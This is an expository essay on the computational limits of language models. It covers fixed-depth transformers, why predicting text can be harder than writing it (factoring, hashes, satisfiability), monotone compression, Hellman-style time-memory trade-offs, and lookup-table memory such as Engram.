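Ye, He and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to hybrid models in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*. Hybrid models, such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, replace many of the full attention layers with linear ones, which need less computation and carry a state of fixed size through the text, as Mamba does. They show that L − 1 full layers cannot solve a chain of L lookups even with exponentially many linear layers in between, again for sufficiently long prompts and networks that are not too wide.

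The proof covers any recurrent layer, including those that update their state by an arbitrary rule at every token. Such a layer can carry out a chain of steps as long as the text, but it fails at this task because its fixed-size state is too small to hold the large table at the start of the text until the question arrives. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and say its practical implications still need testing.

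Chen, Peng and Wu present their theorem as a justification for experiments in which transformers got worse at multiplying numbers and solving logic puzzles as the number of steps grew. That may be right for the puzzles, but multiplication is in TC⁰, so circuits of a fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length. When a network fails at multiplication, the cause may be too little width or a poor method learned in training rather than too few layers.

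### The constant-time argument at a fixed length

People often argue that a language model cannot solve hard problems in one forward pass because it spends the same amount of time on every token, while hard problems take longer as they get larger.

The work per token grows with the length of the text, but the serial depth stays almost constant. With that correction, the argument is sound for a single network and inputs of unlimited length, provided that the task really requires more and more sequential steps. If there is no shortcut for computing the repeated hash, each network must fail beyond some number of repetitions.

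This doesn't tell us whether a particular network fails on a particular input, because for any fixed number of repetitions, someone could build a network with enough layers to carry them all out. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise caution that their results apply only when n is "large enough", so real transformers may still solve such problems easily when n is small. However, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* points out that problems that are hard in theory often become hard in practice at quite modest sizes. To decide a given case, one has to compare the network's depth with the depth the task needs at that input length.

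Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, and we assume that each one can merge two shuffles, do one lookup or carry out one round of a hash.

| Task | Rounds needed | What fits in 26 layers |
|---|---|---|
| n shuffles of five cups | about log₂ n | about 67 million shuffles |
| n dependent lookups, in the order above | n + 1 | 25 lookups |
| n applications of SHA-256 | 64n | less than one application |

Tracking the cups is "believed out of reach" in the theory, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a modest stack of layers is enough for any text the model will ever read. A list of 67 million shuffles would fill hundreds of long books. Svete and colleagues prove that repeating a block of layers about log n times takes padded transformers beyond TC⁰ to the next level of the parallel class, which includes everything in NC¹. The repeated hash reaches the limit almost at once,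 because each application adds another 64 rounds.

The assumption of one round per layer is only a guess. If all 4,490 steps in the upper bound were available for the task, the model could fit up to 70 applications of the hash. The true limit is probably much closer to the number of layers, because most of a layer's roughly 170 steps go to adding up long lists of numbers. Nobody has proved where the limit lies, and many ordinary calculations fall between the two estimates. For example, a thirty-year mortgage has 360 monthly balances. If each takes a multiplication, a subtraction and a rounding, the last balance takes 1,080 steps in a row, far more than the number of layers but well below 4,490. Nobody has proved whether a network of this depth could compute that balance to the cent without writing down the ones before it.

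## Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it when the writer works things out in one order and prints them in another, as writers often do. For example, a teacher who wants a factoring exercise picks the primes 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8,633 = 89 × 97". A reader who wants to predict what follows the equals sign has to factor 8,633, which is harder than the multiplication the teacher did. In a mortgage table, by contrast, the bank computes the balances in the order the table lists them, so a model that predicts the next balance has to do the same calculation as the bank.

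Suppose the teacher picks two different two-digit primes at random and always writes the smaller one first. There are 21 such primes and therefore 210 pairs, so the choice contains about 7.7 bits. The ideal predictor's expected loss on the line is 7.7 bits whichever part comes first, because

$$p(\text{product})\,p(\text{factors}\mid\text{product})=p(\text{factors})\,p(\text{product}\mid\text{factors})$$

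All 7.7 bits of uncertainty fall on whichever comes first, the product or the factors. The order doesn't change the text's total uncertainty, only whether the predictor has to factor or multiply.

With 300-digit primes, predicting the line is far harder than writing it. About one in 700 numbers of that length is prime, and a computer can quickly test each candidate, so writing the line still takes little computation. But nobody knows how to recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, even with better methods than trying divisors. The main obstacle to trying divisors is how many there are, not serial depth, because any number of helpers could test them at once. The 11-digit number in Cao and Vempala's prompt has about 20,000 primes below its square root, and a product of two 300-digit primes has roughly 10²⁹⁷.

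Ordinary writing has milder cases of this. A crime novelist usually knows who the murderer is before writing the first chapter, a poet may choose the rhyme before the line that leads up to it, and anyone who revises a text can change the opening to suit the ending.

### The argument from hashes

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used this asymmetry to argue against the idea that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. He pointed out that some text on the internet consists of a hash followed by the text it came from. A person can write such a line by applying the hash function once, but a model has to crack the function to predict the second half. He concluded that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one, so the training task keeps rewarding improvement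 beyond the human level.

His other examples included the results sections of scientific papers, news stories, and a person making up nonsense words. In most of these, the predictor lacks context, so even an ideal predictor that sees only the text would be unsure. In the hash example, the predictor lacks only computation, provided that only one plausible text has that hash. The example also shows why "generally" is too strong, because predicting the line is no harder than writing it if the text comes before the hash.

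Critics agreed that perfect prediction is extremely hard, but doubted that we can learn much about trained models from this. One asked readers to imagine rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may well be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program can win a third of its games without breaking the encryption, so the difficulty of perfect play is irrelevant to that program.

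Another critic argued that a system with limited resources uses them where they reduce its errors most, and that inverting hashes reduces errors very little for the resources it takes. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but we can't infer anything about their abilities from that. Another reply was that a model may do its most useful reasoning by imitating the steps that people write down, rather than by working out what they will write. Only experiments can show how far this is true.

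Defenders answered that Yudkowsky had claimed only that the training objective does not cap a model's ability at the human level. That claim is correct, and the critics mostly conceded it. But hashes are a poor illustration of how training could push a model past that level. Training improves a network in small steps, each of which has to lower the loss a little, and a partly correct method for inverting a good hash function does not lower the loss.

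### Formulas followed by their solutions

Factoring and hash inversion are particular problems for which someone might yet find a fast method. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, tie the difficulty of prediction to a whole class of problems instead. They invent a set of texts that each consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One of their formulas amounts to

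(A or not B or C) and (A or not D).

The string 1101 sets A, B and D to true and C to false. This satisfies the formula, so the formula followed by 1101 belongs to the set. The formula is also written in 0s and 1s, in a code that shows where it ends.

A string of n symbols that belongs to the set has weight (1/3)^(n+1), and every other string has weight zero. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, the weights add up to at most

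$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{2^n}{3^{\,n+1}}=1$$

Dividing every weight by the actual total, Z, turns the weights into probabilities. All solutions of a given formula have the same length and therefore the same weight, so each is equally likely to follow the formula.

It is easy to compute the weight of a complete text: put the values into the formula and check whether it comes out true. An autoregressive model, however, has to give the probability of the next symbol when only the formula is there. Write Z(s) for the total weight of all texts that begin with s. After a formula φ, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is

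$$p(1\mid\varphi)=\frac{Z(\varphi 1)}{Z(\varphi)}$$

The example has 11 solutions, eight with A true and three with A false, so the probability is 8/11. Finding it meant counting solutions among 16 combinations of values. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations.

There might be a cleverer way than counting. To show that there probably isn't, Lin and colleagues add a switch to an arbitrary formula φ, as a new first variable. The new formula φ′ is true in two situations:

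- the switch is on, and the other variables satisfy φ
- the switch is off, and so are all the other variables

If φ has m solutions, φ′ has m + 1, and m of them begin with 1. Therefore

$$p(1\mid\varphi')=\frac{m}{m+1}$$

This probability is zero if φ has no solution and at least one half if it has any. The solution with everything off ensures that some text always begins with φ′, since otherwise the probability would be undefined. Anyone who could compute this one next-symbol probability could therefore tell whether φ has a solution. That problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The exact probability also determines m, the number of solutions.

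### Parameters as advice

Training might do the difficult computation in advance and store the results in the parameters. Lin and colleagues allow for this. Their models may have a different set of parameters for every text length n, found with unlimited data and computation or even supplied by an oracle. The parameters only have to be compact, which means that their total size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The time to compute a prediction is limited in the same way.

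Complexity theorists call information of this kind advice. P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with polynomially long advice, which may depend on the length of the input but on nothing else about it. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, but a single bit of advice per length is enough if the only input of length n is a row of n ones that stands for the nth program. This doesn't work for formulas, because exponentially many formulas of the same length would have to share the same advice.

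The theorems assume that NP is not contained in P/poly, which means that no compact advice makes satisfiability easy. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ, which is itself unproved. The main evidence for the assumption is Karp and Lipton's 1980 proof that, if it were false, an infinite series of apparently ever harder classes built on NP would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists don't expect such a collapse.

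For a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the weaker assumption that TC⁰ and NP differ is enough. But the result of Lin and colleagues also applies to recurrent networks, to networks that get deeper and wider as texts get longer, and to any other design with compact parameters and a polynomial amount of computation per symbol.

### What such a model cannot match

For each of the following tasks, Lin and colleagues prove that there is a distribution of texts, with weights that are easy to compute, on which every such model fails:

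- giving the exact next-symbol probabilities (Theorem 1)
- giving positive probability to the possible texts and zero to all others (Theorem 2)
- giving next-symbol probabilities that are right to within some constant factor (Theorem 4)

Theorem 2 follows from the same argument as Theorem 1, which depends only on whether one probability is zero. A real language model can't assign a probability of zero anyway, because its output layer gives every token some probability. So the theorem matters mostly for models designed to give some strings zero probability.

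Theorem 4 is more relevant to real models. It covers predictors that make random choices, as long as each estimate is acceptable more than two thirds of the time, and it requires accuracy only where the true probability is not zero. The proof gives φ′ extra variables that can take any value when the switch is on but must be off when the switch is off. Seven of them multiply the number of solutions with the switch on by 128. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is then 1 if φ has no solution, and at most 1/129 if it has one. An estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability would be at least 0.1 if φ has no solution and at most 0.08 if it has one, so it would show whether φ has a solution. Adding more variables extends the proof to looser guarantees. An estimate within 0.4 of the true probability would also be enough to distinguish 1 from 1/129.

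Theorem 4 still holds when every string has a nonzero probability. Lin and colleagues show this by adding a small positive weight to every string, with the weights shrinking quickly as strings get longer.

Theorem 3 is about ranking, which matters when a model is used to choose the best of several candidate texts. Any such model that gives every possible text a positive probability will rank some impossible text at least as high as some possible one. The proof uses a possible text long enough that the model gives it a very low probability, as it must for most long texts. The proof therefore doesn't show that the model would rank a wrong solution above a right one for the same formula.

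All these theorems concern the worst case, which is rare here. Strings of 100 symbols or more have a total weight of at most (2/3)¹⁰⁰, less than 10⁻¹⁷. Dividing by Z raises their share somewhat, but it stays tiny unless the code makes even the simplest formulas very long. Formulas shorter than 100 symbols have few enough variables for a computer to try every combination of values. By Theorem 1, a model that did this for short formulas and guessed on longer ones would not give the exact probabilities everywhere, but its average loss would be almost exactly the ideal predictor's.

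### The same pairs in the opposite order

The difficulty disappears if the values come before the formula. In the proof of another theorem, Lin and colleagues describe a procedure that writes such texts from left to right. It first chooses the number of variables and their values at random. Then it writes a formula made of clauses, which are lists of conditions joined by "or". It ends a clause only after the chosen values satisfy at least one of its conditions. Every choice depends only on the text already written, so the probability of each next symbol is easy to compute.

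A writer can follow this procedure on scratch paper and then copy out the formula first and the values second, with hardly any extra work. But a predictor that reads the copy has to determine whether the formula has solutions that begin with 1, and the switch argument applies again. This is the teacher's exercise with satisfiability in place of factoring.

Giving the model the formula as a prompt and asking only for the values doesn't help, because the probability that is hard to compute is the one immediately after the formula.

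### Scoring whole texts instead

The weights in these examples are easy to compute for complete texts, so the theorems don't apply to a model that only scores complete texts. Such models, called energy-based, give each string a weight of zero or more, and the weights need not add up to one. Lin and colleagues describe a simple recurrent network that scores formulas with up to three conditions per clause. It has one unit for every possible clause. A clause in the formula switches its unit on, and a value that satisfies the clause switches the unit off. If any unit is still on at the end, the weight is zero.

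An energy-based model can give positive weight to exactly the right texts whenever some polynomial-time procedure can recognize them, but it is less convenient to use than an autoregressive model. Turning a weight into a probability requires dividing by Z, the sum of the weights of all possible strings. Writing a text one symbol at a time requires Z(s) for each beginning s, which is the same sum that was intractable for the autoregressive model. One could instead propose complete texts and keep only the good ones, but this takes a very long time if good texts are rare.

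The intractable sum also complicates training, because the usual method of raising the probability of the training texts requires Z. Lin and colleagues instead used noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the model to tell real texts from artificial ones but uses the data less efficiently. In their pilot experiments, energy-based models trained this way predicted held-out text worse than comparable autoregressive models.

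A hybrid model, which multiplies the probability from an already trained autoregressive model by a learned correction for the whole text, did better. The correction improved the fit slightly in every test on Wikipedia articles, Yelp reviews and news stories, with two kinds of network. The improvement may have been small because ordinary text contains little of the structure that the theorems are about, or because the correction was hard to train, and the experiments don't show which.

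Two other escapes from the theorems are lookup tables of exponential size and models that write hidden intermediate symbols before the visible ones.

### Texts that are hard almost every time

Cao and Vempala consider a distribution in which nearly every text is hard to predict. A generator picks two large random primes, multiplies them, and writes the product followed by the primes. If factoring such products is as hard as cryptographers assume, autoregressive models with a polynomial limit on computation fail to predict the primes from the product once the numbers pass a certain size.

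The model's distribution of texts barely overlaps with the generator's. The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. It is zero if they are identical and one if they have no text in common. If the primes are long enough, the model gives the correct factors a probability of less than 0.5% after all but a negligible share of the generator's products, since otherwise someone could use the model to factor such products. A text from the model can match one from the generator only if its factors are correct, so the two distributions overlap by little more than 0.5%, and their statistical distance is at least 0.99. The same argument works for any distance below one.

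Cao and Vempala's main theorem seems to contradict this. They prove that minimizing the next-token loss of a recurrent network yields a model that passes every sufficiently small test of its next k tokens. No such test can distinguish the model's tokens from real ones by more than a chosen margin ε, averaged over positions in the text. One small test is to multiply the two factors and compare the result with the product, so a model that passed it on these texts would have to factor the product.

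The explanation lies in the running time. The size of the model in the theorem grows only polynomially with k, but the bound on its running time is proportional to

$$(k\,2^k)^{O(k/\varepsilon^2)}$$

For k = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 21 million raised to a power on the order of 2,000. With close to that much time, a network could find the factors by trying every possibility. The theorem helps explain how training on single tokens can produce text that stays coherent over longer stretches, but it doesn't provide an efficient predictor for every text that is easy to check.

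### Prediction as order-preserving compression

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) identifies which distributions have efficient autoregressive models that come close to the ideal predictor. They are the ones whose texts an efficient method can compress to close to the shortest possible average length while preserving alphabetical order. In such compression, which Mazor and colleagues call monotone, if one text comes before another alphabetically, its code must also come before the other's.

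A small example shows why the order matters. There are four possible texts:

| Text | Probability | Code | Three-bit strings that start with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/2 | 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| ab | 1/4 | 10 | 100, 101 |
| ba | 1/8 | 110 | 110 |
| bb | 1/8 | 111 | 111 |

The code's next-token probabilities come from flipping three coins and decoding the result. Six of the eight possible strings give a text that begins with "a", so the first token is "a" with probability 3/4. Four of those six give "aa", so after one "a" the next token is "a" with probability 2/3.

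If codes are up to 1,000 bits long, there are too many strings to count one by one. But because the code preserves the order, all strings that lead to texts with the same beginning form an unbroken block. The predictor can count them by finding the two ends of the block, which takes about 1,000 halvings of the range for each end. This method would not work if the code scattered those strings.

Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns a model into a compressor. The compressor lines up all texts in alphabetical order along an interval of length one and gives each a segment as long as its probability. The code for a text is the binary address of a point in its segment. The compressor finds the segment by adding up the probabilities of all earlier texts, which it can do one position at a time from the model's next-token probabilities. The code is at most two bits longer than the model's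 loss on the text.

Mazor and colleagues prove that a predictor built from a monotone compressor has an average loss no greater than the compressor's average code length. A compressor built from a predictor needs at most two bits more than the predictor's loss on the whole text, however long the text is.

An earlier method by Delétang and colleagues, which works with any compressor, compares how much each possible next token would lengthen the compressed text. Since code lengths are whole numbers of bits, this introduces a rounding error at every token. If one token has a true probability of 60% and the other 40%, giving each 50% adds about 0.03 bits of loss per token, or 29 bits over 1,000 tokens.

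### What happens without the order

Mazor and colleagues also show how much it matters to preserve the order, using an example built from a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Each text consists of 2n pseudorandom bits followed by the n-bit seed that produced them.

An ideal compressor is easy to build. It stores only the seed, because the seed is enough to recompute the rest of the text. This takes n bits, exactly the entropy of the text. But the compressor is not monotone, because sorting the texts alphabetically does not sort their seeds. An efficient autoregressive model has to predict the pseudorandom bits before the seed, and it can't predict them noticeably better than by guessing at random. It loses nearly 2n bits on them alone, so for large n its total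 loss exceeds the ideal predictor's by nearly n bits or more.

If the text gave the seed first, the model would have a loss of n bits on the seed and then compute the rest. As in the teacher's exercise, the two versions contain the same information and are equally easy to write.

This result is about average loss, so it doesn't depend on rare formulas. It needs a stronger assumption, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but an efficient method has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces a given random output. Mazor and colleagues allow the method to use advice, so the existence of one-way functions in their sense implies that NP is not contained in P/poly. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true. Every NP-complete problem could have hard cases even if all the cases that are easy to generate together with their solutions are easy to solve.

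Conversely, Impagliazzo and Luby showed in 1989 that if there are no one-way functions, not even ones that are hard to invert at only some input lengths, then every distribution of bit strings that can be generated efficiently can also be predicted efficiently, with an error as small as any fixed power of 1/n. So, apart from the detail about input lengths, one-way functions exist if and only if some text can be written efficiently but not, on average, predicted efficiently. "Efficiently" here means in any polynomial amount of time, so even without one-way functions, prediction might take vastly more computation than writing, and far more than one forward pass.

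### How much human text is affected

Some problems in linguistics are NP-hard, such as working out how a word should be pronounced under some theories of sound patterns, or matching the phrases of a sentence to those of its translation. But people pronounce words and translate ordinary sentences without much trouble, so the hard cases evidently aren't the ones that come up in conversation. A predictor of human text mostly needs to handle the cases that do. This weakens the broad conclusion Lin and colleagues draw from their theorems and these problems, that autoregressive models lack the right structure to capture such regularities of language.

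No compact autoregressive model can capture some formal languages in P, but the researchers don't know whether this is true of most languages in P. They connect this question to the average difficulty of NP-complete problems, about which most questions are still open.

Some text on the web is hard to predict for cryptographic reasons. Programming tutorials sometimes print a self-signed certificate, a file that begins with a public key and ends with a signature made with the matching secret key. In a common version of RSA, an encryption and signature system whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring, the earlier part of the file determines the signature, so the ideal predictor would have no loss on the signature. A real model that could predict it could forge signatures. But such strings are a small part of human text, and people reading the tutorial skip them.

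People write puzzles, riddles and crime stories so that readers have a chance of solving them. A crossword setter starts from the answers but writes clues that solvers can work out, and a crime novelist is expected to leave enough evidence for an attentive reader to suspect the right person. Most texts whose writer knew the answer first are therefore probably much easier to predict than the constructions in these proofs. A reader may still need an hour of thought to solve one, and a model gets only one forward pass for each token.

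## Storing answers instead of computing them

One forward pass cannot do an hour of work, but it can output the result of that work if the parameters already contain it. Such a result, which someone worked out before the question came up, is a cached answer. For example, people have solved Rivest's 1999 time-lock puzzle, so a network can now learn the solution from any page that prints it. Storing the solution takes the same number of bits no matter how many squarings it took to find.

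The people who wrote the training text, and their computers, did most of the work behind cached answers. Training adds a lot of computation too. A training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass over the same text, so training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 45 trillion times as much as predicting one token. Training also has great serial depth, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained networks with 27 billion parameters in 50,000 such steps. But nobody can direct this computation at a chosen problem. Each step only adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on some text, so 50,000 steps will not square a number 50,000 times. A network can therefore usually recall the result of a long calculation only if that result was in its training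 text.

### A table with every answer

Lin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a table in the shape of a tree. The root stands for the empty text and each branch adds one symbol, so every possible text up to some length has its own node. Each node stores the probabilities of the next symbol. To make a prediction, the model follows the branches for the symbols it has read. This takes about n steps for a text of n symbols, however hard the stored probabilities were to compute, and even if they come from a function that no program can compute.

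The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 places for texts of up to three symbols, each 0 or 1, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ places for texts of up to 100 symbols. The larger tree would record whether each formula that fits in it is satisfiable, but no network could store a tree that large.

At the other extreme, a model with unlimited time per prediction needs very few parameters, if some program can compute the distribution. Real networks are somewhere in between, and how much computation a given amount of storage replaces depends on the problem.

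### Multiplication

At 2 bits per parameter, a network would need roughly a billion parameters to store the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 9,000 such numbers, so there are 81 million ordered pairs. Each product has up to eight digits, or about 27 bits, and the full table takes about 2 × 10⁹ bits. For eight-digit numbers, the table has 8.1 × 10¹⁵ entries of about 53 bits and needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ parameters, 200,000 times the size of a trillion-parameter network. Storing each pair in only one order would halve these figures. A network also could not learn the larger table from text, because writing out each product once would take more tokens than the web contains.

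The usual school method for multiplication needs only the products of single digits and a rule for combining them. There are also methods between the two. Split each eight-digit number into two four-digit halves, so that the first number is 10⁴a + b and the second is 10⁴c + d. Then

$$(10^4a+b)(10^4c+d)=10^8\,ac+10^4(ad+bc)+bd$$

For 12,345,678 × 87,654,321, the four products to look up are 1234 × 8765, 1234 × 4321, 5678 × 8765 and 5678 × 4321. Shifting and adding them gives 1,082,152,022,374,638. Cutting the numbers into shorter pieces shrinks the lookup table further but takes more lookups. The table below allows pieces to begin with zeros, so the four-digit lookup table is slightly larger than before.

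| Length of pieces | Entries in the table | Parameters at 2 bits each | Lookups per eight-digit product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 4 digits | 100 million | 1.3 billion | 4 |
| 2 digits | 10,000 | 66,000 | 16 |
| 1 digit | 100 | 330 | 64 |

The lookups don't depend on each other, so a network could do them all in one layer and add up the results in a few more. A little extra computation replaces nearly all of the storage, although a trained network might not use any of these methods. The saving is so large because products of long numbers are made up of products of short ones, a kind of structure that a good hash function lacks.

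### Hellman's tables

Cryptographers have studied how far storage can replace computation when a function has no known structure to exploit. In *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Hellman (1980) considered an attacker who has a block of text and its encrypted form and wants the key. If there are N possible keys, the attacker can try them all, which takes N operations and almost no memory. Or the attacker can encrypt the block under every key in advance and store the results, which takes N words of memory but reduces finding a key to one lookup. Hellman found a method in between that finds a key with about N^(2/3) operations and N^(2/3) words of memory.

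His method stores only the first and last numbers of long chains. For example, a toy function squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder on division by 101. Starting from 2, it gives 5, 26, 71, 93 and 65, and the table stores 2 and 65. To find a number that the function turns into 71, the method applies the function to 71 repeatedly until it reaches a stored endpoint, which gives 93 and then 65. It then returns to the start of that chain, 2, and works forward through 5 and 26 to 71. The answer is 26, the number just before 71.

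Two chains that reach the same number are identical from there on, so one table covers only a small share of the keys. Hellman therefore uses about t tables of chains of length t, and each table uses a slightly different version of the function. This takes about N/t words of memory and t² operations, and both equal N^(2/3) when t is the cube root of N. Preparing the tables takes about N operations, as many as trying every key, but the attacker only has to do it once.

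Hellman's design for finding the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard stores 10¹³ bits, whereas a list of all the keys would take about 4 × 10¹⁸. He estimated that after a year of preparation, each key would cost about $10 to find, compared with $5,000 by trying them all. Oechslin later halved the number of calculations with a variant called rainbow tables, described in *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*. Openwall quotes his result from 2003: with 1.4 gigabytes of tables, he could recover a Windows password from its hash in 13.6 seconds, for 99.9% of about 137 billion possible passwords. A plain list of those passwords would take over 600 gigabytes.

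In 1990 Andrew Yao proved that if such a method can use the function only by evaluating it, its memory multiplied by its time must be at least about N, the number of possible inputs. If N is a trillion and memory and time are equal, each must be at least about a million. According to *Data Structures Meet Cryptography* (2019), known methods achieve this when every output comes from exactly one input. For a random function, the best known method needs about 100 million of each, and for the worst functions about a billion. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (2026) reports that Yao's lower bound has not been improved. One reason is that any improvement would prove new limits on circuits, which is notoriously difficult.

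### What carries over to a network

Yao's limit applies to a network that treats a function as a black box, with its parameters as the memory. If the network can evaluate the function t times in a forward pass, it can shrink the table by a factor of about t at most. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul show that this saving can be achieved when t is small, up to about log N / log log N, which is around seven for a trillion inputs, ignoring constant factors. At one round per layer, a 26-layer network cannot complete one application of SHA-256, so the network would have to store the whole table to invert SHA-256, unless someone finds a weakness in the hash.

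Being right only some of the time doesn't help much. *Lower Bounds for Function Inversion with Quantum Advice* (2019) gives a lower limit of about εN for methods that need to succeed on only a fraction ε of the inputs. A network that recovered 1% of the inputs would still need about 1% of the memory or time required to recover them all.

Hellman's larger savings rely on long chains, and he points out that parallel machines cannot speed up the successive steps of a chain. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) notes that in nearly all the best methods, each evaluation depends on the one before. A forward pass has too few layers to run a chain of a million steps. However, Hirahara, Ilango and Williams adapted such tables to fixed circuits, which resemble a trained network more closely than Hellman's machine does. Their circuits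 find the shortest input that produces a given output. If that input has 100 bits, the circuits need on the order of 2⁸⁰ gates, about a million times fewer than brute force but still far more than any network has.

Building Hellman's table is only analogous to training a network. Hellman chose what to store, but training would be unlikely to find his method even in a network with room for it, because a partly built set of chains recovers hardly anything and so barely lowers the loss. Hellman also counts a lookup as one operation however large the table is, whereas an ordinary dense network uses every parameter in every forward pass, so more storage means more computation.

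Websites defend against rainbow tables by adding a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it. A table prepared for one salt is useless for any other. Similarly, if the numbers in a word problem change, a network that has stored the original solution can't reuse it without some calculation.

### Which answers are worth storing

Storing an answer, like storing a fact, lowers the loss more when the answer comes up more often. The difficulty of the original calculation matters only because it determines whether the network could have computed the answer instead. Among answers it cannot compute, the network should first store those that people ask for most often.

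Suppose there are Q different questions and the frequency of the r-th most common one is proportional to 1/r. This pattern is known as Zipf's law and describes word frequencies fairly well. It is only an assumption for questions, but it shows how coverage grows. A network that stores the K most common answers can handle the following share of what people ask:

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{K}1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{Q}1/r}\approx\frac{\ln K+0.58}{\ln Q+0.58}$$

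The table assumes a trillion different questions, 50 bits per answer and 2 bits per parameter.

| Answers stored | Parameters | Share of questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 27% |
| 1 million | 25 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 25 billion | 76% |
| 40 billion | 1 trillion | 89% |
| 1 trillion | 25 trillion | 100% |

The full table takes a thousand times as much storage as a table of the most common questions, but it covers only about 25 percentage points more of what people ask, because the added part consists of an enormous number of questions that each come up very rarely.

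Coverage reaches 100% in the example only because the number of questions is limited. With 10¹⁶ different questions, roughly the number of products of two eight-digit numbers, a trillion parameters would cover only 67%. If frequencies fall somewhat more steeply, in proportion to 1/r^1.1, a trillion parameters cover about 92% even when the number of questions is infinite. In that case, ten times as much storage reduces the uncovered share by only about a fifth.

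### Memory outside the layers

A system can store more answers by keeping them outside the network's parameters. Lin and colleagues describe systems from around 2020, such as the kNN language model of Khandelwal and colleagues, in which the network searches an indexed copy of its training text and combines the results with its own prediction. The copy is not compressed, so it grows in proportion to the text, but preparing the index takes much less computation than training. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a store may reduce the computation needed for a prediction, much as their tree does.

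Indexing a text to find short patterns is closely related to Hellman's problem of inverting functions. *Data Structures Lower Bounds and Popular Conjectures* (2021) cites a proof that a compact solution to either problem would give a similarly compact solution to the other, apart from logarithmic factors.

In 2025 and 2026, several groups added large lookup tables to the network itself. *NGM* (2026) lists half a dozen such designs. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University developed one called Engram. It uses the last two tokens as one key and the last three as another. Eight hash functions map each key to one row in each of eight tables, and the network joins the 16 rows into one vector. It multiplies this vector by a gate, a number between zero and one that depends on the rows and the context so far. If the stored content doesn't fit the context, the gate should be close to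 zero.

The network reads 16 rows however large the tables are, so the tables can grow without adding computation. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the computer can fetch the rows from cheaper memory before the layer needs them. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed an 8-billion-parameter network by 2.8%.

To measure the benefit, Cheng and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts networks that all used 3.8 billion parameters per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One network had 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer replaced with a table of the same total size. Another had the same number of experts removed but a larger table.

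| | No table | Table of 5.7 billion | Table of 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

At equal size, the table lowered the loss by less than 1%. It barely changed the score on obscure facts, as one would expect if moving parameters from experts to a table doesn't increase total storage. Reasoning scores improved much more. Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

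Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement in reasoning to the layers that the table frees for other work. They cite an earlier experiment in which a network took six layers to go from representing "Wales" as a country to representing "Diana, Princess of Wales". With a table, the network can look up such a phrase in its second layer. They also compared the vectors inside the two networks of equal size, which have 30 layers each. The vectors at layer 5 of the network with the table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the other. The network with the table also came close to its final prediction in earlier layers. But the layer comparison used the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most, so it doesn't show that every prediction gains seven layers. Similarity between vectors also doesn't show that the network uses the freed layers for longer chains of reasoning.

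In smaller experiments, the loss was lowest when the table took 20–25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. When the table took about 60%, the network was only about as good as one without a table. Cheng and colleagues conclude that memory cannot replace computation in this range.

Switching off the table after training shows which abilities depend on it. The network kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% on a reading test whose answers are in the prompt. vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* covers a newer model with the same kind of memory, and lists 196 billion parameters in its tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that setting these tables to zero cut the model's PopQA score by 36.8 points, from about 52. These drops show where training put the facts, but a network trained without tables would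 have stored many of the same facts in its other parameters.

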